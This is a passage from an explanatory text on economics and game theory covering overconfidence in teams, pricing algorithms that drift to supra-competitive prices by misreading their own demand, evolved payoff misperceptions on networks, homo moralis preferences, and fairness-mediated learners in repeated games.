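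Evidence from firms is less favourable. Studies that Ludwig and colleagues review found that managers who overrate their own ability make more harmful mergers and investments. This does not contradict the theory of teams, in which the benefits of overconfidence come from extra effort that colleagues want, not from unwise mergers.

Overconfident people may also claim too much credit. *Who's Really Doing the Work* recounts that John Lennon and Paul McCartney claimed shares in writing "Eleanor Rigby" that add up to 150%. People can overclaim without meaning to, because they know more about their own work than about anyone else's. A working paper by Daniel Stein, Derek Schatz, Juliana Schroeder and Jennifer Chatman, described in UCLA Anderson Review, reports six experiments suggesting that teams need accurate claims of responsibility to function well and that overclaiming can demotivate colleagues.

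These findings concern what people say about finished work, while Gervais and Goldstein's theory concerns what they expect from future work. The same inflated self-image could easily produce both. In Bruhin and colleagues' experiment, the pair split the revenue equally regardless of what they believed, so an overconfident person could work more but couldn't demand a larger share. But if two people who each did half of a job can bargain over the proceeds, and each sincerely believes they did 60%, their claims add up to 120% of the proceeds.

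## Pricing algorithms that misread their own demand

When two price-setting owners gave their agents a fictional cost, both prices rose by 9%. In the same market, pricing software can raise prices by 50% without anyone planning it, by misestimating demand from its own sales.

A retailer with thousands of products can't know how customers will respond to every price, so it may let an algorithm try different prices and record the profits. These algorithms often ignore the retailer's competitors, which makes the problem much simpler. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, cite an estimate from Amazon that only 2.4% of sellers used pricing algorithms that accounted for rivals' prices. They ask what happens when two competing sellers each use software that ignores the other.

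### Two readings of the same market

Suppose again that production costs nothing and that each seller sells 1 − *p* + 0.5*r* units, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. Selfish sellers who know this charge 0.667 and earn 0.444 each. A cartel would charge 1, and each member would earn 0.5.

Now suppose that neither seller knows the formula. Each looks only at its own past prices and sales, fits a straight line to them, and charges the price that would be most profitable if the line were correct. The slope of the line is the seller's estimate of how much its sales change when it raises its price by 1.

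If the rival's price moves independently of the seller's own, its changes act as random noise and average out, so the seller estimates the true slope of −1. The seller still doesn't realise that its sales depend on the rival's average price, but this does no lasting harm because each seller adjusts to whatever the other is charging, and both end up at a price of 0.667.

If the two prices always move together, a seller that raises its price by 1 loses one unit of sales because of its own increase and regains half a unit because of its rival's. The seller sees only the net loss of 0.5. Its data fit the line 1 − 0.5*p* perfectly, and the best price on that line is 1, the cartel's price.

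In a 2020 online appendix, Hansen and colleagues derive both results for any straight-line demand. In cases between the two, the rival's price tends to be higher by *c* when the seller's own price is higher by 1. The estimated slope is then −(1 − 0.5*c*), and prices settle at 1/(1.5 − 0.5*c*).

| Rival's co-movement, *c* | Estimated slope | Price | Profit of each seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
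| 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.800 | 0.480 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

A seller that charges 1 is making a mistake, because it would earn 0.563 instead of 0.5 if it cut its price to 0.75 while its rival stayed at 1. But if both cut to 0.75 at the same time, each sells 0.625 units, exactly as the faulty line predicts, and earns only 0.469. The sellers' forecasts come true every time, so they get no hint of their error, unlike the overconfident team members, who kept earning less than they expected.

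Their customers pay for the error. When both prices rise from 0.667 to 1, the sellers gain 0.111 between them and customers lose 0.389.

### How independent algorithms fall into step

The example assumes that prices move together. Hansen and colleagues show how this can happen when the sellers' algorithms have no contact with each other. They study a standard method called *upper confidence bound*, or UCB, which gives each possible price a score:

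average profit so far at that price + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the current period and *n* is the number of times the algorithm has tried the price. In each period, the algorithm charges the price with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. In period 100, the bonus is about 1.52 for a price tried four times and 0.43 for one tried fifty times. The algorithm therefore keeps returning to rarely tried prices, but less and less often. For a seller that really has no competitors, this method eventually finds the best price.

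UCB uses no randomness except to break ties, so two copies with identical records make identical choices. Hansen and colleagues prove that this is enough to produce high prices when sellers choose between only two prices and demand doesn't vary randomly. The sellers then face a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price is cooperation, and the donation game's payoffs can illustrate the proof.

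Each algorithm tries both prices once in the first two periods. If they do so in opposite orders, each has a record of −1 for the high price and 3 for the low price. These records favour the low price, but they are identical, so the algorithms always choose the same price from the third period on. The high price now brings each of them 2 and the low price brings 0. The early results gradually lose weight in the averages, and the share of periods at the low price shrinks towards zero. If the algorithms happen to start in the same order, they choose the same price from the beginning.

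Random variation in demand can prevent this, because it gives the two algorithms different records, so they experiment at different times. Hansen and colleagues simulated sellers with 91 possible prices, from 0.10 to 1.00, in a market where the competitive price was 0.40 and the cartel price 0.80. They ran 500 simulations at each level of noise, each lasting two million periods.

| Signal relative to noise | Median price | Runs with the two prices within a cent |
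|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% |

At the noisiest setting, each seller earned 95% of what it could have earned against its rival's actual prices, compared with 81% at the least noisy setting. The algorithms thus ended up further from their best replies when they had better data about each experiment.

Two further simulations directly changed the correlation between the sellers' experiments. When both sellers used a method that picks a random price 1% of the time and otherwise charges the price with the best record, prices stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. When one seller used UCB and the other instantly matched its price, prices followed those of a monopolist. These simulations are the best evidence that correlated experiments cause the high prices.

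Hansen and colleagues also looked for the pattern in 2014 and 2015 Amazon prices for 830 products. The correlation between the top two sellers' prices tended to be close to either 0 or 1. For products with the steadiest demand, judging by the flow of new reviews, these two prices were more correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the theory, but the data didn't include the sellers' algorithms or costs, and a shared supplier could also make two prices move together.

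### How much error a seller would want

Suppose one of the two sellers charging 1 learns the true slope while its rival still believes it is −0.5, and both then adjust to each other's prices. The accurate seller, which cares only about its own profit, charges 0.727 and earns 0.529. Its rival, still under the full distortion, charges 0.909 and earns 0.413, less than it would have earned in ordinary competition.

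Against the same rival, a seller that believed the slope was −0.833 would earn 0.533, a little more than one that knew the true slope, because its slightly higher price would lead the rival to charge more too.

In *Naive analytics*, Berman and Heller (2025) look for biases that firms would have no reason to correct. Their equilibrium has the same two conditions as a biased-belief equilibrium, but the errors concern how customers respond. They find that firms competing on price underestimate how sensitive customers are to price and charge too much. Firms also overestimate how effective their advertising is and overspend on it, which Berman and Heller say matches observed behaviour.

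Under their conditions, the two sellers in the example would each estimate a slope of −0.866, charge 0.732 and earn 0.464, almost the same as when owners invent a cost. The strategic benefit can therefore sustain an error of about 13%, while experiments that always coincide produce an error of 50%, which lasts only as long as the sellers can't detect it from their data.

Berman and Heller's firms all earn higher profits than in the Nash equilibrium if their actions are complements, and lower profits if they are substitutes. Suppose the two firms choose quantities instead of prices, and each receives a price of 1 minus its own output minus half of the other's. Each would underestimate by 13% how much its own output lowers its price. Both would produce more than in the Nash equilibrium and earn 0.155 instead of 0.160, while their customers would benefit.

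Hansen and colleagues suggest that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified", that is, to keep using a model they know is wrong. Two sellers charging 1 earn more than two with accurate models. But either could earn still more by correcting its own model, so deliberate misspecification would have the same weakness as any other cartel.

### How fragile the result is

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, argue that the danger is limited. They study a large class of learning methods that almost never choose an option with a clearly lower average reward than another. They prove that these methods reach the Nash equilibrium or prices next to it in standard models of price competition. Among the simple learning methods in their main experiments, high prices lasted only when every seller used the same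 version of UCB. Mixing in a different method quickly brought prices down, and the tendency toward high prices was much weaker with more than three sellers.

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, extend Hansen and colleagues' work and find that high prices can arise even when the two algorithms are not perfectly symmetric. They had pairs of algorithms play prisoner's dilemmas with many different payoffs. Two UCB algorithms with different exploration bonuses still settled on the high price in 41.3% of 73,000 simulations. When one algorithm started up to 99 rounds before the other, they settled on it in 37.7% of 71,000 simulations. These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Bichler and colleagues, who mixed different methods, while Douglas and colleagues varied the settings of one method. Sellers who buy their software from the same company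 are closer to the situation Douglas and colleagues studied.

Douglas and colleagues also work out how closely the algorithms' choices must coincide. In the donation game, an algorithm comes to rate cooperation above defection if the difference between its partner's rate of cooperation when it cooperates and when it defects is more than 1/3. This is the same ratio of cost to benefit that rare altruists had to exceed in meeting each other. Cooperating in the same rounds helps sustain cooperation between the algorithms, much as meeting other altruists helps sustain altruism, even though neither algorithm gains anything by cooperating in a given round.

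If both algorithms keep choosing at random with some fixed probability, as in the usual version of the random method, they never settle on the high price. But a seller has a reason to phase out these experiments, because they keep costing money after it has apparently found the best price. Douglas and colleagues find that high prices become possible again once the randomness fades.

Many firms use a simpler method than UCB and fit a demand curve to past sales, as in the worked example. The outcome depends on what the firms already know about demand. In 2015, as Hansen and colleagues recount, William Cooper, Tito Homem-de-Mello and Anton Kleywegt showed that sellers reach the Nash price if they know the true slope of the line and estimate only its height, but reach the cartel price if they know the height and estimate the slope. If they must estimate both, they can end up above or below the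 competitive price, depending on where they start.

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, examine which of these outcomes to expect. In their model, sellers first try random prices independently, then repeatedly refit the line and charge the price that looks best. Suppose that both sellers in the example start by experimenting around 0.5. Each finds that it should charge more, so both prices rise. Because the prices rose together, each seller's new data make it look as if raising the price loses few customers, so both raise their prices further.

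Baek and colleagues prove that, with very small initial experiments and enough time, two sellers who start at the same average price end up at 1 if that price is below 0.667, and stay where they started if it is between 0.667 and 1. If their starting averages differ, at least a quarter of the possible combinations are certain to lead to prices above the competitive level. Simulations based on the rental market in Greater Boston, with varied apartments and more realistic demand, also produced high rents.

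Light and Wang's *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about sellers who never stop experimenting. Their prices converge to the Nash equilibrium if their experiments are independent, or if each seller observes all its rivals' prices and includes them in its model. Unlike in Baek and colleagues' model, new independent evidence keeps arriving, so the correlation from early price movements can't dominate the data.

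Light and Wang doubt that sellers' price experiments are always independent in practice. Online platforms limit how often software can update prices, which encourages sellers to change prices in batches at the same times of day. Sellers may also use the same repricing service or all run promotions on Black Friday. When such experiments are positively correlated and sellers see only their own prices, prices settle above the competitive level. When sellers see the prices of some rivals but not others, prices can settle below that level. In one of Light and Wang's examples, this happens to small sellers who all watch one large competitor.

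Evidence from real markets doesn't yet show whether prices rise because pricing algorithms misread demand or because they learn to respond to each other. Douglas and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that prices rose in markets with two competitors when both adopted pricing algorithms, but the prices alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Mistakes, threats and the law

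In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated sellers that used *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. The algorithms could observe past prices and learned to charge high prices without communicating. According to Calvano and colleagues, a seller that undercut the others could expect them to cut their prices in return. This works like conditional cooperation in the repeated donation game. A seller that expects retaliation need not be wrong about anything, so correcting its estimate of demand wouldn't lower its price.

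*Less than meets the eye*, a paper presented in 2024, disputes that account. It attributes both the high prices and the apparent punishments to simultaneous experiments and slow learning, and argues that neither causes the other. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated algorithms that operate batteries and likewise suggest that imperfect exploration, rather than sophistication, could be responsible. If these papers are right, some behavior that looked like learned threats is closer to algorithms misreading their own demand.

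The same question arises for language models that set prices, which Fish and colleagues (2024) and Keppo and colleagues (2025) have studied, as Baek and colleagues note. Answering it would require knowing whether the model could profit from a lower price once its rivals had responded, which a high price alone wouldn't show.

The distinction matters in law because the usual test for price-fixing is whether competitors had an agreement. Douglas and colleagues explain that US courts look for circumstantial evidence, such as regular communication or conduct against a firm's own interest, and argue that their algorithms produce no such evidence. The point about self-interest is debatable, because a seller that charges 1 when it could earn more at 0.75 is acting against its interest, though by mistake rather than by agreement with its rival.

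Many legal scholars therefore see a "liability gap". Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that existing US law can close it, because the assumptions that justify tolerating unspoken coordination between human managers don't hold for algorithms. Lawsuits over competitors' use of the same pricing software are somewhat different, because a court can examine the competitors' link to a common supplier as well as their prices.

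Douglas and colleagues discuss a proposal to forbid algorithms from basing their prices on those of competitors. This could prevent retaliation, but it would not affect sellers who already ignore their rivals. It might even make matters worse, because data on rivals' prices bring Light and Wang's sellers back to the competitive price. Those data don't help if the prices have always moved together, since no statistical method can then separate the effect of a seller's own price from that of its rival's.

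Regulators could instead try to make the experiments independent. Abada and Lambin find that a regulator may be able to restore good outcomes by requiring algorithms to learn separately or by intervening while they learn. Sellers also have a private reason to experiment independently. In the worked example, a seller that tested a few prices at times it chose itself would discover that it was overcharging, and would profit from a lower price until its rival discovered the same.

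## Misperceived payoffs that evolve on a network

A seller that misreads its demand can find the error by testing a few prices on its own, but an agent born with a false idea of its payoffs cannot correct it if it never sees the true ones. Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014), in *Evolving useful delusions*, simulated a population of such agents. Each agent inherits its perceived payoffs, makes the choice that looks best to it, and reproduces according to its true payoffs. Agents cannot see what others perceive. When preferences are hidden, selection normally favours selfish agents, yet accurate perception died out in some of these simulations.

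### A map of possible games

Kaznatcheev and colleagues set the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0, which only fixes the units. Two numbers are then enough to describe what an agent thinks it is playing:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | *U* |
| Defect | *V* | 0 |

Each pair of numbers is a point on a map of games. The map has twelve regions, one for each ranking of the four payoffs, but they fall into four areas according to the agent's best choice:

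- *U* below 0 and *V* above 1: defect whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
- *U* above 0 and *V* below 1: cooperate whatever the other does.
- *U* below 0 and *V* below 1: do the same as the other, as in an assurance game.
- *U* above 0 and *V* above 1: do the opposite, as in the hawk-dove game.

The donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3 has *U* = −0.5 and *V* = 1.5. The altruist with α = 1/2 and the mistaken believer with the same perceived payoffs both have *U* of about 0.17 and *V* of about 0.83, where cooperating is always best.

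The true game stays the same throughout a run. In a friendly world, where the benefit of cooperation is 13/3 times its cost, the true game has *U* = −0.3 and *V* = 1.3. In a competitive world, where the benefit is 19/9 times the cost, it has *U* = −0.9 and *V* = 1.9. Both are prisoner's dilemmas.

### How the agents choose and reproduce

An agent keeps two estimates: *p*, the probability that a partner cooperates when the agent cooperates, and *q*, the probability that a partner cooperates when the agent defects. In reality the two are equal, because partners choose without knowing what the agent will do, but the agent has to learn this. Each estimate is

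(times the partner cooperated + 1) / (times the agent made that choice + 2)

so a newborn starts with 1/2 for both. The agent cooperates if *p* + (1 − *p*)*U* is greater than *qV*, using its own perceived *U* and *V*. A newborn that perceives the friendly world correctly expects 0.35 from cooperating and 0.65 from defecting, so it defects. One that perceives *U* = 0.2 and *V* = 0.8 expects 0.6 and 0.4, so it cooperates. One time in ten, an agent does the opposite of what it intended, which gives it some experience of both choices.

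The agents occupy a random network of 500 sites, each with three neighbours. Each cycle has three steps:

1. Every agent plays with each of its neighbours, and updates its estimates after each game.
2. A random tenth of the agents die.
3. The neighbours of each dead agent compete to fill the empty site with an offspring. A neighbour's chance of winning is proportional to its true payoff in that cycle.

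This is a *death-birth* rule. The offspring inherits its parent's *U* and *V*, but not its estimates. The inherited values mutate by up to 0.1 with a probability of 5%. An agent plays about 30 games in its life on average. The first generation is scattered at random over the map, with about a quarter of the agents in each of the four areas.

In the friendly world, most agents came to perceive a game in which cooperation was the only rational choice, and after 2,000 cycles none perceived a prisoner's dilemma. In the competitive world, cooperation was far less common. Most agents there perceived a prisoner's dilemma, and a minority perceived hawk-dove or a related game.

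Earlier work on the psychologist Donald Hoffman's theory that perception evolves to be useful rather than true had included a penalty for accurate perception. In Kaznatcheev and colleagues' model, accurate agents lost without any such penalty.

### Why it works when nobody can see it

An offspring settles next to its parent and perceives almost the same game, so agents with similar perceptions end up as neighbours. A cooperator therefore has more cooperators around it than a defector does, and agents don't need to recognise each other for this to happen.

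Kaznatcheev and colleagues used a 2006 theory by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak to predict that cooperation would give way to defection where the benefit is three times the cost. A rough count explains this threshold. When a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty site, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. It receives one extra benefit but pays the cost three times, once for each neighbour. The count is accurate when payoffs only slightly affect reproduction. The friendly and competitive worlds lie on either side of the threshold, and the donation game with a benefit of 3 lies exactly on it.

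Rare altruists needed σ, their probability of meeting another altruist, to exceed the cost-to-benefit ratio. So in this respect, a network where each agent has three neighbours works like a σ of 1/3.

Kaznatcheev and colleagues point out that an agent who suddenly perceived its payoffs accurately in the friendly world could still exploit its neighbours, but only in the short run. Leaving aside accidental choices, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 3 per cycle and would earn 3.9 by defecting. The extra payoff helps the defector reproduce, but its offspring settle beside it and defect too. Once it has one such neighbour, the two earn 2.6 each, less than a cooperator surrounded by cooperators. In the competitive world, a lone defector earns 5.7 and two neighbouring defectors still earn 3.8 each, so accurate perception can keep spreading.

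The delusion therefore benefits a lineage, whose members are neighbors and are affected by each other's choices, but it never benefits the individual at a given moment.

### Quasi-magical thinking

The agents might instead perceive their payoffs correctly but reason badly about their partners. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky coined the term *quasi-magical thinking* for acting as if one's choice could influence something it can't, without believing that it does. They found that people cooperated more readily when they didn't know what their partner had chosen. Joanna Masel argued in 2007 that this could come from a sensible shortcut, in which someone who knows little about other people learns about them quickly by assuming that they are like herself.

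In the simulation, a quasi-magical agent learns both from what its partner did and from what it would have done in the partner's place. Each time it cooperates, it adds an imagined cooperation to its record, and each time it defects, it adds an imagined defection. If its partners actually cooperate 60% of the time whatever it does, then with enough experience it will estimate that they cooperate 80% of the time when it cooperates and 30% when it defects. The gap between the two estimates approaches 1/2 for any true rate of cooperation.

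An agent that knows the true payoffs cooperates when this gap is greater than the ratio of cost to benefit. Douglas and colleagues derived the same condition for pricing algorithms. The ratio is 0.23 in the friendly world and 0.47 in the competitive one, so an experienced quasi-magical agent cooperates in both.

In friendly worlds, agents cooperated significantly less when they knew the true payoffs and only their way of reasoning could evolve than when their perceived payoffs could evolve. One possible reason is the learning rule. A newborn quasi-magical agent has equal estimates for cooperating and defecting, so it starts by defecting. If all its neighbours cooperate, its estimate for defecting stays at 1/2, the same as its untested estimate for cooperating. It keeps defecting until it cooperates by accident, which takes ten games on average, or a third of a typical life. If an agent is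 instead born with perceived payoffs that always favour cooperating, it cooperates from its first game.

In the competitive world, the bias would instead lead experienced agents to cooperate where the network doesn't reward cooperation, and Kaznatcheev and colleagues found that agents did not adopt it there. When only perceived payoffs could evolve, some cooperation survived in worlds so competitive that, in theory, it should have disappeared. When both payoffs and reasoning could evolve, the switch from cooperation to defection came closest to the predicted point.

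### *Homo moralis*

The partly selfish, partly moral preference that Alger and Weibull found to be stable when similar agents tend to meet is called *homo moralis*. Write π(*x*, *y*) for the true payoff from choosing *x* when the other player chooses *y*. *Homo moralis* maximises

(1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*)

The weight κ on the second, moral part is the agent's *degree of morality*. For larger groups, *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) interprets the agent as considering what it would earn if each of the others switched to the agent's strategy with probability κ.

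The stable κ equals σ for a simple reason. Rare newcomers who choose *z* in a population that chooses *x* meet each other with probability σ, so they earn

(1 − σ)π(*z*, *x*) + σπ(*z*, *z*)

on average. This is the *homo moralis* formula with κ = σ. Residents with that preference have already made the choice that maximises it, so they leave newcomers nothing better to do.

For κ = 1/3, the value that corresponds to the network's threshold, the formula turns the friendly world into a game at *U* = 0.13, *V* = 0.87, where cooperating is always best, and the competitive world into one at *U* = −0.27, *V* = 1.27, which is still a prisoner's dilemma. So *homo moralis* would cooperate in the first and defect in the second, as most of the simulated agents did. The agents didn't converge on those two points, and selection didn't push them there, because agents in the same area of the map generally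 behave alike. Alger and Weibull's result is limited in the same way, since *homo moralis* drives out only newcomers who behave differently from it.

The match with the network is only an analogy, because the theorem takes the matching process as given and leaves out competition between neighbours for space. *Evolution of preferences in group-structured populations* (Alger, Lehmann and Weibull, 2020) studied groups connected by limited migration. There, the preferences that resist invasion include a further motive, which arises from limited group resources and the risk of conflict with other groups. The strength of this motive depends on group size and migration, among other things.

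In the externality game, a population of *homo moralis* with κ = 1/3 puts in the same effort as a population of altruists with α = 1/3, but the two types can behave differently in a stag hunt. Suppose hunting hare always yields 1, while hunting stag yields 3 if both players do it and nothing otherwise. An altruist with α = 1/2 who expects the other player to hunt hare will also hunt hare, because hunting stag alone helps nobody. *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/2 will still hunt stag, because half of the payoff from both hunting stag is 1.5, which is more than the 1 from hunting hare. Alger uses this kind of game to show that *homo moralis* can be stable where altruism isn't.

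*Homo moralis* behaves much like a quasi-magical thinker but needs no false belief, as Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024) note in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*. They looked for such reasoning in an experiment where participants could take a gain that imposed a loss on an anonymous person, much like selling someone a defective product. Each participant had an equal chance of being the one who decided, but was reminded of this for only some decisions. Participants took the gain less often when reminded. Concern for the other person's loss alone wouldn't explain the difference, because the loss was the same with or without the reminder. Participants also took the gain more often when the instructions described it as a sale, so a person's degree of morality may not be as fixed as an inherited trait in a model.

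### What the delusion adds

In Ohtsuki and Nowak's theory, agents inherit cooperation or defection and perceive nothing. The theory still predicts roughly where the simulated agents stop cooperating, so the network may explain most of the cooperation, and the delusion may only be how a self-interested agent comes to cooperate.

*Perceptual Rationality* (Salahshour, 2025) makes this comparison directly. Agents play in groups of five, and each can contribute 1 to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor *r* and divided equally, so a contributor gets back *r*/5 of its own contribution. Agents inherit a perceived cost and a perceived benefit, and contribute if the perceived benefit is larger. Cooperation evolved only when *r* was fairly large, and reached about the same level as among agents that inherited their choices directly. This was true both on a lattice, where each agent has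 four neighbours, and in a well-mixed population, where groups form at random.

The perceptions remained extremely varied. An agent that thinks the benefit is twice the cost acts the same way as one that thinks it is ten times the cost, so selection hardly favors one over the other. Even if we know that a population has evolved to cooperate, we therefore know little about how deluded its members are.

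Perception mattered more once agents could also inherit a tendency to adopt the average view of their group. Such an agent contributes in an optimistic group but not in a pessimistic one. Cooperation then evolved both on the lattice and in well-mixed populations, but more so on the lattice. However, agents can only adopt their group's view if they know what the others perceive, so the distortion is no longer hidden. When agents knew either the true cost or the true benefit and could misperceive only the other, their average perception tended to follow the true value with an optimistic bias.

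Misperception can also affect whom agents imitate. In *Reciprocity-based cooperative phalanx maintained by overconfident players* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2018), cooperators and defectors on a lattice compare payoffs with a neighbour and tend to copy whoever did better. Overconfident agents inflate their own payoff in this comparison. At a low noise level used in the paper, an accurate cooperator that earned 3 copies a neighbouring defector that earned 3.3 with a probability of 95%. If the cooperator overestimates its own payoff by 20%, the probability falls to 5%. Overconfidence also makes defectors less likely to copy cooperators, but they rarely did so anyway, so it hurts defection more. Moderate overconfidence raised cooperation substantially, and underconfidence raised it to a lesser degree. Neither had any effect in a well-mixed population.

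### Networks, visibility and mutation

A network matters much less when agents can see each other's preferences. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) lets the weight that agents place on the other player's payoff evolve, and assumes that everyone can see everyone else's weight. In a prisoner's dilemma, this can produce conditional cooperators, who care enough about the other player to cooperate with a cooperator but not with a defector. They make altruism advantageous by withholding cooperation from selfish agents. Placing the agents on a lattice raises cooperation only slightly above its level in a well-mixed population.

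Conditional cooperators can exist in this model only if the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to more than the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited. In every donation game the two sums are equal, so any agent altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator also cooperates with a defector. The friendly and competitive worlds are both donation games, so visible altruism of this kind would have failed in both. Local reproduction succeeded in one of them without agents' altruism being visible.

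Where conditional cooperators exist, they don't take over permanently. They sometimes fail to cooperate with each other, so unconditional altruists do better and multiply. Selfish agents then spread by exploiting the altruists, and the conditional cooperators recover because they defect against selfish agents.

A network doesn't guarantee cooperation among agents with hidden preferences, because how they reproduce also matters. Salahshour and Couzin also simulated agents that inherit their choices directly in a prisoner's dilemma on the lattice. Cooperation could evolve when the chance of reproducing rose exponentially with payoff, but not when it was proportional to payoff. The useful delusions also depend on a particular reproduction rule, in which neighbours compete to fill a site after a death.

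Mutation could in principle matter too. In Kaznatcheev and colleagues' simulation, an agent at *U* = 0.5, *V* = 0.5 is at least five mutations away from having a descendant that perceives a prisoner's dilemma, so new exploiters rarely arise in a population well inside the cooperative area. This can't explain how the delusion first spread, since a quarter of the first generation perceived a prisoner's dilemma. Kaznatcheev and colleagues report that their main results hold for other mutation settings, provided mutations aren't too frequent.

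In both of the 2025 models, a mutant can take any value in the permitted range, so a selfish agent can appear among altruists in a single step. Replacing these jumps with small changes made no important difference in Salahshour's model, and Salahshour and Couzin also found their results robust to how mutations arise. Mutation rate and population size had more effect on visible altruism. When either was small, one type could take over completely by chance, and the population then alternated between periods of high and low cooperation.

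## Learners that pursue fairness and joint gain

On the network, a delusion helped agents because their neighbours tended to share it. A distortion can also help an agent with a single, selfish partner if that partner is still learning how to play, because the distortion can change what the partner learns about the value of cooperating. *Evolutionary (in)stability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulated pairs of learners with different objectives to see which earned more in the long run.

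### How the learners play and learn

Two learners play the same game repeatedly, with a 99.9% chance of another round after each one. Each uses a *memory-one strategy*, which depends only on the previous round. It consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round (both players cooperated, only the learner did, only the partner did, or neither did). For tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last choice, the last four probabilities are 1, 0, 1 and 0.

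Every so often, a learner considers changing each probability in its strategy by a random amount of up to 0.1. A selfish learner adopts the new strategy if it would earn more against the partner's current strategy.

McAvoy and colleagues compare this with *fairness-mediated team learning*. A learner of this kind either asks whether the new strategy would raise the two players' total payoff, or asks whether it would narrow the gap between their payoffs. If the current gap is *d*, it looks at the total with probability

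exp(−*d*²/2σ²)

and at the gap otherwise. The number σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, the value for the donation game, the learner always looks at the total when payoffs are equal, 61% of the time when they differ by 0.1, and only 1% of the time when they differ by 0.3.

The learner's welfare weight α is 1 when it looks at the total. When it looks at the gap and is behind, α is −1, so it will accept a loss if its partner loses more.

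### An escape from mutual defection

Take a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, and suppose both learners always defect. Two selfish learners never leave this state, because cooperating a little more would only cost them. One fairness-minded learner can get both of them out. Here is how it might happen if that learner responds only to its partner's last choice:

1. Both players earn 0, so the fairness-minded learner tries to raise the total. It starts to cooperate in 5% of rounds. It now earns −0.05 and its partner earns 0.10.
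2. The selfish partner goes on defecting, which is still its best choice.
3. The gap of 0.15 makes the learner look at fairness about two-thirds of the time, and it then cuts back its cooperation. Each time it adopts a new strategy, its response to cooperation also shifts at random. These shifts have no effect on payoffs while the partner always defects, so they can accumulate.
4. Suppose the learner now cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and 5% of the time after its partner defects. If the partner tries cooperating in a tenth of rounds, the learner cooperates in 10.5% of rounds instead of 5%. The partner's payoff rises from 0.10 to 0.11, so it adopts the change.
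5. The learner's own payoff rises from −0.05 to 0.095. The two payoffs are nearly equal again, so it goes back to raising the total.

The partner gains in step 4 because its cooperation raises the learner's chance of cooperating by 55 percentage points, more than the cost-to-benefit ratio of 1/2. This ratio is also the threshold for the pricing algorithms. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) derive the threshold in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* for strategies that respond only to the partner's last choice. If the learner had cooperated only 50% of the time after the partner cooperated, the partner's experiment would have lowered its own payoff to 0.09, and it would have gone back to defecting.

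McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs of learners with random starting strategies. About 6% of selfish pairs reached mutual cooperation, and nearly all the rest ended in mutual defection. When one learner in the pair was fairness-minded, over 99% of pairs reached mutual cooperation. They also prove that such a pair can't settle at mutual defection in any donation game. Both players' payoffs are equal at mutual defection, so the fairness-minded learner tries to raise the total payoff, and a little cooperation always raises it.

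Both objectives are necessary. Like the simple altruist, a learner that pursued only the total payoff usually ended up cooperating unconditionally while its selfish partner defected. One that pursued only fairness got equal payoffs, but often low ones. One that combined fairness with its own payoff did about as badly as a selfish learner.

Unlike visible altruism, this distortion works even if the partner knows nothing about the learner's objective. The partner only has to recognise whether changing its own strategy would increase its payoff. The fairness-minded learner needs more information because it has to compare both players' payoffs, and a partner that could hide its gains might still exploit it. The simulated learners also judge every change without error, which a real learner with a few rounds of experience could not do.

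The distortion makes learners more likely to reach an equilibrium that already exists. In the games McAvoy and colleagues studied, two selfish learners could sustain the same payoffs as two fairness-minded learners, but they are less likely to reach those payoffs.

### Games where one learner can't raise the total alone

The table shows how often pairs reached an approximately efficient outcome in other repeated games.

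| Game | Two selfish learners | One selfish, one fairness-minded |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns pays best | 5% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma where cooperating alone lowers the total | 3% | 20% |
| Stag hunt where cooperating alone raises the total | 63% | 90% |
| Stag hunt where cooperating alone lowers the total | 38% | 60% |
| Hawk-dove game where mutual yielding pays best | 25% | 98% |

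In the first game, each player gets 3 when both cooperate. When only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the cooperator loses 1, so players who take turns defecting average 4 each. Pairs with a fairness-minded learner almost always found this pattern, although they did not know in advance that it yields more than mutual cooperation.

Stag hunts are harder. In the less favourable one, two players who defect earn 2 each. If one of them cooperates alone, it gets 0 and the other gets 3, so the total falls from 4 to 3 and a fairness-minded learner rejects the change. Two such learners can therefore be stuck in an outcome that both want to leave, although they are less likely to end up there. *Homo moralis* would leave if κ were above 1/2, because it would then value cooperating alone at more than the 2 it gets from defecting.

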